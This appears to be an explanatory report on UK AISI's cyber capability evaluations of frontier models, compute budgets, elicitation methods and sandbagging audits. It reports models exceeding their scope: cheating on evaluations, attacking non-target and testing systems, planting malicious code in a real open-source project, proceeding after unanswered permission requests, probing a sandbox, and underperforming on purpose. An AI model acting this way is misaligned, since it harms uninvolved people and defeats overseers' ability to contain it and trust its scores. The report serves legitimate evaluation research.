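AISI's suite has 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks test skills such as breaking into websites, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI gave recent models five attempts at each task and capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens on the two easier levels and 50 million on the two harder ones.

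No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts. Digital Watch reports that in the GPT-5.5 evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. Mythos Preview's score there is lower than the 73% in AISI's own post, perhaps because AISI changed the task set or rescored some runs in between.

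The order of the top two models means little. The four percentages are consistent with 21 tasks attempted five times each, which would mean GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72. The gap of at least 16 percentage points between these two and the older models is much harder to attribute to chance.

### The simulated network attacks

Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, while a real attack may need dozens of steps across many machines. To test whether models could carry out such an attack, AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a company network that the attacker has already entered. The agent has to steal data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, including exploring the network, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours.

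*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual setup. The agent reasons and acts in a simple loop, with a standard set of security tools. Software condenses the agent's history when it gets too long. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, and GPT-5.5 was the second. The table combines AISI's April results with later ones from *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May.

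| Model | Finished "The Last Ones" | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, version tested in April | 3 of 10 attempts | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not listed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not listed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |

With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The evidence on some older models is weaker still, because AISI gave Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and two of OpenAI's coding models only five attempts each with the full token budget. A model that succeeds in one attempt in ten on average would fail all five about 59% of the time. The average number of steps completed is a better basis for comparison because it also counts progress in unfinished attacks.

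In April, Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never reached the rest, which a score of zero alone would not have shown. AISI therefore did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

The newer version of Mythos Preview then finished "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. It also did better than the earlier version on "The Last Ones", but that could be luck, since two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much in the same direction nearly one time in five. AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can noticeably change its estimate of what the best models can do. Testing only an early snapshot risks missing such a change.

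### What AISI had ready before the models arrived

AISI has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023, adding harder tests as the models improved. It started by questioning models in chat, then moved on to capture-the-flag tasks and later built the ranges. AISI reports that the best models in 2023 could complete apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone with less than a year's experience, and that by 2025 the best models were starting to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years' experience.

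AISI had also published results for seven models on two ranges by late March 2026. It had worked with Irregular, a private security lab, on how large token budgets need to be for cyber tasks. So when Mythos Preview arrived, AISI already had the networks, the scoring, an estimate of how long a person would take, and older models' scores for comparison. It mostly had to connect the model, run the tests and check the results.

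AISI did little to tailor the tests to either model, as far as its published accounts show. It used a simple scaffold, which lets it compare scores with those of older models but, as AISI acknowledges, understates what models can do.

### Why cyber suits a short window

A program can score a network attack almost as easily as a capture-the-flag challenge, so testers don't need specialists to grade hundreds of answers, as they often do in biology. They can also run many attempts at once on separate copies of the network, so ten attempts need not take much longer than one, while an eight-week laboratory trial can't be shortened that way.

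Unlike biology testers, cyber testers can also have the model do something very close to the dangerous act. A simulated server can run the same software as a real one, so a successful attack on it is direct evidence of the model's skill.

The simulation's safety depends on how well it is isolated, though. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on its own research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators.

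Finally, testers can reset a range and reuse it. UK AISI later ran its tasks and ranges on models that anyone can download, and found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

### Whether ease or risk put cyber first

AISI has not explained how it chose the order of its tests of Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. It has said that it follows cyber to help governments prepare and to support bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British businesses on security. Its April post ended with advice to organizations on updates, access controls and logging. Cyber also meets the two main criteria in AISI's 2024 rule for choosing risk areas, since the potential harm is large and the government has its own experts.

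The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks skill at cyberattacks is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently. If so, a developer could release a model that is much better at hacking without having tried to, and testers can't use the developer's intentions to decide which models to check. That would be another reason to test cyber skills at every launch.

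The level of risk probably explains why AISI invested in cyber. It began the work when models could barely do beginners' tasks, and it built ranges that no model could yet finish, which would be odd if its only reason was that cyber was easy to test. But risk alone doesn't explain why the cyber results came out first. AISI also lists biological weapons and loss of control as serious dangers, and it had a prebuilt suite for sabotage, yet the sabotage results took two weeks longer to appear. Sabotage is harder to score than a capture-the-flag task, which may explain some of the delay.

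The order of publication also doesn't reliably show the order of testing. AISI often withholds biology results for security reasons, so it may have tested biology as early as cyber. In the United States, President Trump's June 2026 order also concentrates on cyber, but CAISI tested GPT-5.5 for biological risks as well.

A team with five days will naturally start with the tests that produce a clear number by the second day, and may never reach an area where the danger is greater but the tests are slow. AISI's publications don't show whether that happened here.

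### Networks without defenders

AISI's ranges were easier targets than most well-run companies. They had no security staff trying to stop the attack and no software to detect intruders. The agent also faced no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a human attacker who did so might be locked out within minutes.

AISI therefore wrote that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks on its own once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The Decoder noted the same limit for GPT-5.5.

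The ranges have no defenders, so they work like the easy tests that Mougan and colleagues recommend, which are reassuring only when a model fails them. By April 2026 the best models were passing, so the ranges no longer offered reassurance about those models. AISI wrote that ranges without defenses would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish the strongest models from one another, and that it planned to add active monitoring and simulated incident response.

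### How quickly the suites age

AISI's May post measures progress on cyber tasks by time horizon, as METR does for software. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. At the newer rate, the time horizon grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with less than threefold at the older one.

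The estimate requires a model to succeed 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens per task. Other work gives similar figures. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested ten security professionals and put the doubling time for cyber at 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Leaving out any one model kept AISI's own estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That estimate relies partly on guesses about how long experts would take, because AISI timed them on only a little over a third of the tasks.

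Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did far better than the trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because the two models could complete nearly all the tasks in its test suite. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them, and with the sixth once AISI removed the token cap.

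AISI's test suite looked hard enough to last two years, but it was nearly too easy in less than one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, launched in September 2025, could reliably complete tasks in the suite that take an expert 16 minutes. At one doubling every 4.7 months, models would have needed about 26 months to reach 12-hour tasks. Mythos Preview was completing them within eight. The comparison is rough, because it rests on very few long tasks and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time at cyber tasks.

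The trigger in AISI's 2024 plan also stops working once models solve nearly every task in a suite. The plan moves testers to deeper work when a new model clearly beats earlier ones, but even a much better model can't clearly beat one that scores 98%. To keep its suite usable for comparisons, AISI held the token cap at 2.5 million, which is low for recent models because they gain a lot from larger budgets. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate time horizons.

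Developers have the same problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company retired two of its older cyber tests in September 2026 because models had reached top scores on them. GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test that asks models to exploit known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI thinks the score may be too high, because the model had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one case, the model failed to exploit the flaw in the task and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended.

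AISI responded with a harder range called Zero Energy. In the earlier ranges, the designers had planted vulnerabilities for the agent to find. For AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), they built a company network with no deliberate way in and had its security design reviewed. GPT-6.2 Astra still broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

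Zero Energy still had no security team watching, AISI had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the model a head start. But the best model's success rate was already at the maximum when AISI first published results for the range. Testers can still learn something from how long an attack on such a range takes and what it costs.

### Cheating, and scores nobody has checked

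Automatic scoring can confirm that an agent found the flag but doesn't show how. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AISI counts an action as cheating if it breaks the task's rules or goes outside the task's scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. Without being prompted to cheat, models looked up solutions online, attacked machines that were not the target and probed the testing software for the answer.

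AISI used a language model to search the records for cheating attempts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of runs in which it found one:

| Model | Runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These figures are minimums, because the monitor may have missed some attempts, and they count all detected attempts, many of which fail. AISI says its staff review transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and that it knows of no successful cheating in them. This statement covers the April scores for both models, though AISI can only rule out cheating it is able to recognize.

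A score that nobody has checked is much less reliable. Suppose GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview cheated on expert tasks at the rates in the table, every attempt to cheat worked, and none of those runs would have succeeded honestly. GPT-5.5's score would then fall from 71.4% to 60.0% and Mythos Preview's from 68.6% to 60.8%, reversing their order. This is the worst case, and AISI's review makes it unlikely. But if nobody reads the transcripts, cheating could distort the scores by more than the gap between these two leading models.

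A capability score is a minimum only if the model solved the tasks without cheating, though testers usually treat it as one because they reason that better elicitation could only raise it. Until someone has read the transcripts, the true score could be higher or lower than the reported one, so an early score is best used to decide what to examine next. If testers have to brief a developer before they finish reading, they can report which successes they have and haven't confirmed.

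Checking for cheating is slow because ten attempts at "The Last Ones" can use up to a billion tokens, far more than a team can read in a week, even if much of that is the same text processed repeatedly. Testers also can't rely on asking the model. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently report cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI warned that pressure on outside testers to work quickly could make it hard to do the checking needed for a high-confidence result.

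One case also showed that cheating could be a security problem. AISI had set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside internet service to try to break into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off an alert and did no damage, but AISI wrote that it could have worked against less secure systems.

### The incident of July 2026

A week after AISI published its findings on cheating, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system. The data came from a cyber evaluation that had been running since July 25, in which AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI's *Incident Report* confirms the press figure of 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. It attributes two of the actions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest to Mythos 5.

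The most serious incident was the attempt to plant malicious code in an open-source project. Agents also sent messages and files directly to real people and left material online that later agents found and used. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm, but in some cases only a vigilant member of the public had prevented harm.

The two OpenAI actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs with such actions were Mythos 5's. That is 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These rates are a poor guide to how the two models would behave elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and the runs were not independent, since some agents picked up what others had left behind.

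AISI's choices contributed to the incident. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a real attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber filters to see the models' full ability. Both are ordinary elicitation methods. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. That mistake can't fully explain the incident, since agents did the same in some runs where they had everything they needed.

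AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered it quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic said the incident showed the need for a broader discussion of how to test capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Irregular had a similar problem the same month. Its tests were supposed to be offline, but a configuration error connected them to the internet, and a model broke into a real website that had the same address as a fictional target.

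AISI found evidence about the agent's propensities during a test of its capabilities. The score would not have revealed the behavior, because it depended only on whether the agent reached the flag. AISI's general security monitoring caught the behavior, and staff then read the transcripts to find out what had happened. Afterwards, AISI scanned about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

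AISI could not establish when the agents knew they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed it was all part of a fictional exercise. An agent that attacks a real project because it thinks the project is fake has made a different kind of mistake from one that knows the project is real, though the maintainer faces the same malicious code in both cases.

### A new test for GPT-6 Astra

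AISI turned the incident into a test and ran it on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model. OpenAI's system card of September 3 included the main findings, so the test was ready no more than 37 days after AISI discovered the incident. AISI described the results on September 28 in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

AISI could work that fast partly because it reused Petri, the auditing tool it had used for its sabotage tests. This time the internet was simulated too, so no action could reach a real person. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra a difficult cyber task in which previous attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. It then tested whether the model would attack outside projects to get what it needed.

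GPT-6 Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports a much higher figure for the behavior, probably because it uses a different set of scenarios or a different way of counting.

The drop from 12% to 0.4% suggests that a clear rule would have prevented much of the trouble in July, if Mythos 5 responds to instructions as GPT-6 Astra does. Even with the rule, an organization that ran a thousand such tasks could still expect about four attacks.

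In a subset of runs likely to produce the behavior, the model's reasoning always addressed what was in scope, so the model had not simply overlooked the limits. It often asked the user for permission, then sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply.

GPT-6 Astra also often reasoned about whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is simulated, the 12% is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. AISI noted that models in earlier incidents had wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated before attacking, so a model that believes it is in a test may still attack a real system. AISI was running further experiments to measure how much this belief affected GPT-6 Astra's behaviour.

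AISI ran the new test in the same testing window as its sabotage suite, which again found no sabotage, and four tests of how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning. It did not manage to test monitoring on long agent tasks, and it said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. The missing test matters particularly for cyber evaluations, because AISI planned to monitor them partly by reading the summaries of the model's reasoning that OpenAI's interface provides, and up to 80% of those summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.

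## Experiments on how compute budgets and elicitation change test scores

AISI and CAISI often suspected that their pre-launch scores were too low, but they had little time to find out by how much. AISI has since measured this in experiments with no launch deadline, mostly by giving models the same tasks with larger token budgets.

### Larger budgets in cyber tasks

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment with Irregular, the private security lab. They tested unnamed frontier models released through November 2025, and each organization used part of its own private set of cyber tasks. AISI capped each attempt at 50 million tokens. Irregular capped each attempt at 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step in which the model acts and sees the result.

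Older models gained from the larger token budgets, but newer models gained more, and their success rates were still rising at the higher budgets. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a team with a 10 million cap would have recorded those tasks as failures.

The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points. Gaining another 5.4 points would mean doubling the budget again, to 100 million tokens per attempt.

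Each attempt was still fairly cheap. At AISI's 50-million cap, attempts cost around $10 on average, and none cost as much as $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 cyber tasks in AISI's next study would cost about $3,600. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. With a tiny budget, almost nothing succeeds, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is a sensible guide to what an attack would cost a criminal, but a worse guide to a model's limit, because a budget set there can cut off the late, expensive successes that a security agency may most want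 to know about.

The experiment is good evidence that larger budgets matter, but weaker evidence of how much they matter for any one model. AISI wrote that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely and that it could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

### Software, mathematics and medicine

In mid-2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the work beyond cyber, with full results in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. AISI tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. It gave each model ten attempts at every task and let it submit many answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, AISI told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other half only that the answer had been saved. AISI counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was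 correct.

The table gives average results for four of the five benchmarks. The usual budget is the highest limit in AISI's estimate of common practice. Success rates at that budget are calculated by subtracting AISI's reported gain from the rate at the cap.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget → AISI's cap (tokens) | Success at usual budget | Success at cap | Still rising at the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
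| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million → 10 million | 64% | 66% | Yes, for all six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million → 30 million | 67% | 67% | For some models |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million → 10 million | 51% | 63% | Mostly for newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 → 5 million | 30% | 42% | For a few models |

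On the two software benchmarks, the usual token limits were high enough to capture most of the gains, but much lower limits were not. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. A tester who capped the budget at 1 million tokens to save time would have missed that improvement.

For the fifth benchmark, HealthBench, AISI graded medical conversations against rubrics written by doctors. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak. If so, a biology team would gain less than a cyber team from raising the token cap alone. But the models had no tools on HealthBench, and CAISI's DNA questions in 2024 showed that tools can make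 a large difference in biology.

For cyber, AISI reused earlier results, so the 8% figure in the new post does not independently confirm the one from March. All ten models tested on the 71 capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI counted a model as "still improving" if its score rose by at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in budget, which is a low bar. On "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven models on two cyber ranges, also reports no plateau.

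AISI estimated models' time horizons, meaning the length of cyber task they could complete 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours. AISI also found that time horizons grew about 60% faster over the past year when measured at the larger budget, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

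Newer models usually gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, so a low token cap can hide the difference between them. This is a particular problem for AISI's three-tier plan, because a first test with a low cap may understate the newest model's abilities the most. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

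### Why longer and repeated attempts help

A longer attempt gives an agent time to notice a mistake and recover from it. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the agent has a 95% chance of getting each one right. If a single mistake ends the attack, it succeeds about 19% of the time (0.95³²). If the agent can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, that rises to about 92%. Real steps vary in difficulty and some mistakes are permanent, but even a modest ability to recover can raise a low score substantially.

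Long tasks also need a minimum number of tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and the trend implies billions for a week of work. No model finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a hundred attempts capped at 10 million tokens each would probably all have failed, even if the model could finish the attack on a larger budget.

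Repeated attempts help in a different way. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

For a model that succeeds 5% of the time, the formula gives:

| Attempts (k) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |

A tester who makes one attempt will therefore usually miss an ability that an attacker with 50 attempts would almost certainly find.

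Real attempts are not fully independent because they share the same model, prompt and scaffold. A gap in the model's knowledge or a broken tool can make all of them fail. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) treats repeated answers to a prompt as independent but warns that conditions on the developer's servers, such as temporary faults or traffic limits, can also introduce correlations. Ignoring those correlations makes the results look more certain than they are.

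The formula can also give wrong results when p is an average over different tasks. Suppose a model solves half of the tasks in a suite 10% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average is still 5%, but fifty attempts per task would solve only about half of the suite, not the 92% that the formula gives. Testers should therefore apply the formula to each task separately.

With a fixed number of tokens, testers must choose between one long attempt and several short ones. AISI compared the two by dividing each benchmark's full cap among ten attempts and counting a task as solved if any of them succeeded. Success rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only three to six points on the other three benchmarks in the table. Ten short attempts began to beat one long attempt at about 219,000 total tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 5 million or more on the other three.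 Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath three of the six models did worse.

Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues offer an explanation in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*. For any one task, the number of tokens a model needs to succeed varies fairly little between attempts. Attempts that stop well short of that number nearly always fail, however many the model makes. The curve for a whole benchmark is smooth because it combines many tasks that need different numbers of tokens.

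*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares longer sessions with independent restarts, using four agent systems on four benchmarks. Several systems initially gained more from a longer session, but at the largest budgets all four gained more from restarting. A sensible test therefore uses several attempts, each long enough to finish the task.

### AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments

The token budget is only one part of elicitation. In July 2025, AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* set out a checklist for improving prompts, tools and scaffolds without drawing false conclusions from the results. It cites research suggesting that such techniques can raise performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

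AISI's summary gives no times for the steps. The costs in the table are estimates for a team with a week or two.

| Step | What testers do | Likely cost in a short window |
|---|---|---|
| Set a baseline | Score the model with a standard setup, to measure later gains against | Mostly computing |
| Run a pilot | Try the experiment on a few tasks | A few hours to a day, during which the full runs must wait |
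| Keep tuning and scoring apart | Adjust the setup on one group of tasks and take the final score from another | Little time if testers divide the tasks in advance, but fewer tasks count toward the score |
| Fix gross failures | Read transcripts and repair broken tools or unclear instructions | Skilled staff time, and perhaps a second full run |
| Improve the prompts, tools and scaffold | Try alternatives and keep what helps | Days of skilled work for each risk area, with no natural end |
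| Record all results, including failures | Write up what did and did not help, in a common format | A little time each day, which saves work on the next model |

Tuning and scoring on separate tasks matters because testers who try enough prompts will find one that does well by luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 25 tasks, whichever prompt it gets. If testers try 20 prompts and report the best score, that score will average nearly 70%. On new tasks, the winning prompt would score about 50%. NAAIMES calls tuning on the scored tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

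The rule leaves testers with a difficult choice if they find a problem during the final run. If a tool broke, they can repair it and rerun the affected tasks, because those failures don't measure the model's ability. But if the model chose a poor strategy, rewriting the prompt to guide it through those tasks would turn them from scored tasks into tuning tasks. A team near the end of its testing window may have no unused tasks left, in which case it has to report the lower score with an explanation.

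Before a testing window opens, testers can build a good general scaffold, in addition to the preparation AISI already does. They can also decide which attackers to imitate, since attackers differ in technical skill, expert knowledge and computing resources, according to the protocol. But they can't know in advance how a new model will misuse its tools or misread its instructions, as the o1 tests showed.

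AISI describes the more creative parts of elicitation as evolving norms and has set up a working group to coordinate them.

### Stopping once a score is precise enough

Testers can free up some of the resources for deeper testing by cutting runs they don't need. AISI built optstop to do this by stopping tests early. While a test runs, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that should contain the model's true success rate with a stated probability (97% by default). It stops the runs when the interval becomes narrower than a width the tester has chosen.

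*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the stopping rule. The tool applies it to repeated attempts at one task and to a whole group of tasks. It can also stop testing when more data no longer narrows the interval. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool treats the interval as five times wider than it is. To meet a target width of five percentage points, the interval would then have to be narrower than one point.

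Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 questions and ten attempts per question. He completed every run and compared the full score with the score at the point where optstop would have stopped. On average, stopping there would have avoided 81% of the attempts and changed the score by 0.6 percentage points. The largest change was 2.2 points.

The savings were lower on pass/fail tests, at 59% to 84%, because a pass or fail gives less information than a graded score. Most cyber tasks are pass/fail, and AISI typically makes five attempts at each one, not ten, so there are fewer attempts to cut. The extra caution about rare successes never applied in the main experiment, because the lowest success rate was about 5%, and Pilditch checked it separately.

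Even so, testers could use the saved tokens for much longer attempts at hard tasks. Suppose a team plans 2,000 attempts of 2.5 million tokens each, or 5 billion in total. Cutting 73% of the attempts, optstop's average in Pilditch's pass/fail settings, would free about 3.65 billion tokens. That would cover 73 attempts of 50 million tokens each, enough for five attempts at each of 14 hard tasks. Pilditch recommends this kind of shift, toward tasks at the edge of a model's ability and tasks where success is rare.

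Testers need to be careful about which runs they cut. AISI's *Early Stopping*, a guide to a feature of its Inspect testing software, suggests skipping further attempts at a task after several consistent results. But a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 77% chance of failing five in a row. When a task represents a serious danger, testers could treat repeated failures as a reason to try a larger compute budget.

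### Precision is not the same as a limit

A precise score shows how well a model does in one setup. Suppose a model succeeds in 200 of 2,000 attempts with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Its success rate in that setup is almost certainly between 8.5% and 11.5%. Another 20,000 attempts would narrow the range but would not show what the model could do with 50 million tokens, a better scaffold or a tool it lacked. According to *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a pass rate alone does not show whether more engineering would let the model solve more tasks.

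Pilditch calls optstop's threshold a "precision *target* rather than an accuracy guarantee". In one of his simulations of pass/fail tests, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. A narrow interval can therefore somewhat overstate certainty, even about the setup that testers used.

To estimate a model's limit, testers have to change the setup and see whether the score moves. AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether larger budgets still let a model solve harder tasks. If the score is still rising as the budget grows, it is a lower bound on the model's limit, provided the successes are genuine.

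A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but the test setup can also cause the flattening. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the unsolved attempts ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer, not because it ran out of tokens. A scaffold that pushed it to try something different might have raised the score. AISI used one simple scaffold throughout the study, so its results do not show how much a better one could raise scores.

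Testers can spot a poor setup by comparing their scores with the developer's, but only if they know what limits the developer used. AISI looked at 61 published sources, including papers, system cards and leaderboards, for results on its five main benchmarks. It found no stated token limit in 42 of the sources.

### What money can buy within days

More attempts, larger token caps and fresh runs of older models are the easiest ways to deepen testing because separate attempts can run at the same time, but the developer must be able to supply the computing power. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks, all using their full 50 million tokens, would use almost 18 billion tokens, or about 68,000 per second over three days. Many attempts would end early, but a testing team may still need to agree on capacity with the developer before testing starts.

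Spending more does less to speed up a single long attempt, because each step depends on the last. AISI mentions a software task on which a recent model used up to a billion tokens. If 50 million tokens take five hours, a billion would take about four days even if nothing went wrong, which could leave no time for a second try before launch.

Testers who are short of time but not money can run more short attempts in parallel. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) compares sequential and parallel reasoning in competitive programming. With 160,000 tokens, sequential reasoning scored about 0.49 and parallel reasoning about 0.45, but parallel reasoning finished sooner. Combining the two gave the best results. Those problems are much shorter than a network attack, and splitting the tokens between attempts could lower scores far more on long tasks.

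Small runs can help testers decide where to use a large compute budget. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens each were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. Those runs use at most 20 million tokens in total, less than a thousandth of the maximum for the full evaluation of 107 tasks. A team could do them on the first day to check whether a model is a real advance. But the researchers found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, so testers can't use small runs to tell whether it has gained a particular dangerous ability.

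Improving a scaffold takes people who know both the tasks and how models fail. A language model can search transcripts for faults, but NAAIMES advises testers to check such tools against human judgments on a sample. Extra staff can divide up the work of reading transcripts, but they are less useful for designing a better setup if they have never seen the tasks, so a team largely has to hire and train staff before the model arrives.

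Other ways of testing in more depth can take far longer than a testing window, even when a team has enough staff. These include building harder tasks and timing experts on them, and studying whether a model helps people in a laboratory. A larger token budget can't replace this work. For example, if the hardest task in a suite takes an expert 12 hours, the suite can't directly show whether a model can do a week's work, however much compute the testers use.

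## An experiment on finding abilities that a model hides

Larger token budgets and repeated attempts help a model that is trying to succeed, but they may do nothing for one that is sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than it could. Sandbagging can reduce a model's success rate to zero, and then no number of attempts will produce a success. The model's score also stays flat as the budget grows, which testers would normally take as evidence of a real limit.

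*White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that AISI staff checked past testing runs across many models and tasks for overt signs of sandbagging. They found none, though some models had recognized tests or declined tasks without openly refusing. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a note by the law firm CMS on an AISI report, says that models can sandbag when prompted to, but that there is no evidence yet that they do so spontaneously. These findings are only mildly reassuring, because a search for overt signs could easily miss a model that sandbags well.

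### The auditing game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well evaluators can find a model that sandbags, or hides its abilities. AISI ran the experiment with Anthropic and the safety research group FAR.AI, and published the results in December 2025. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A blue team of about the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

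The red team had to prove that the hidden abilities were real. Each sandbagging model therefore had a password, a feature of the prompt that restored its full performance. With the password, it had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test. The blue team did not have the passwords.

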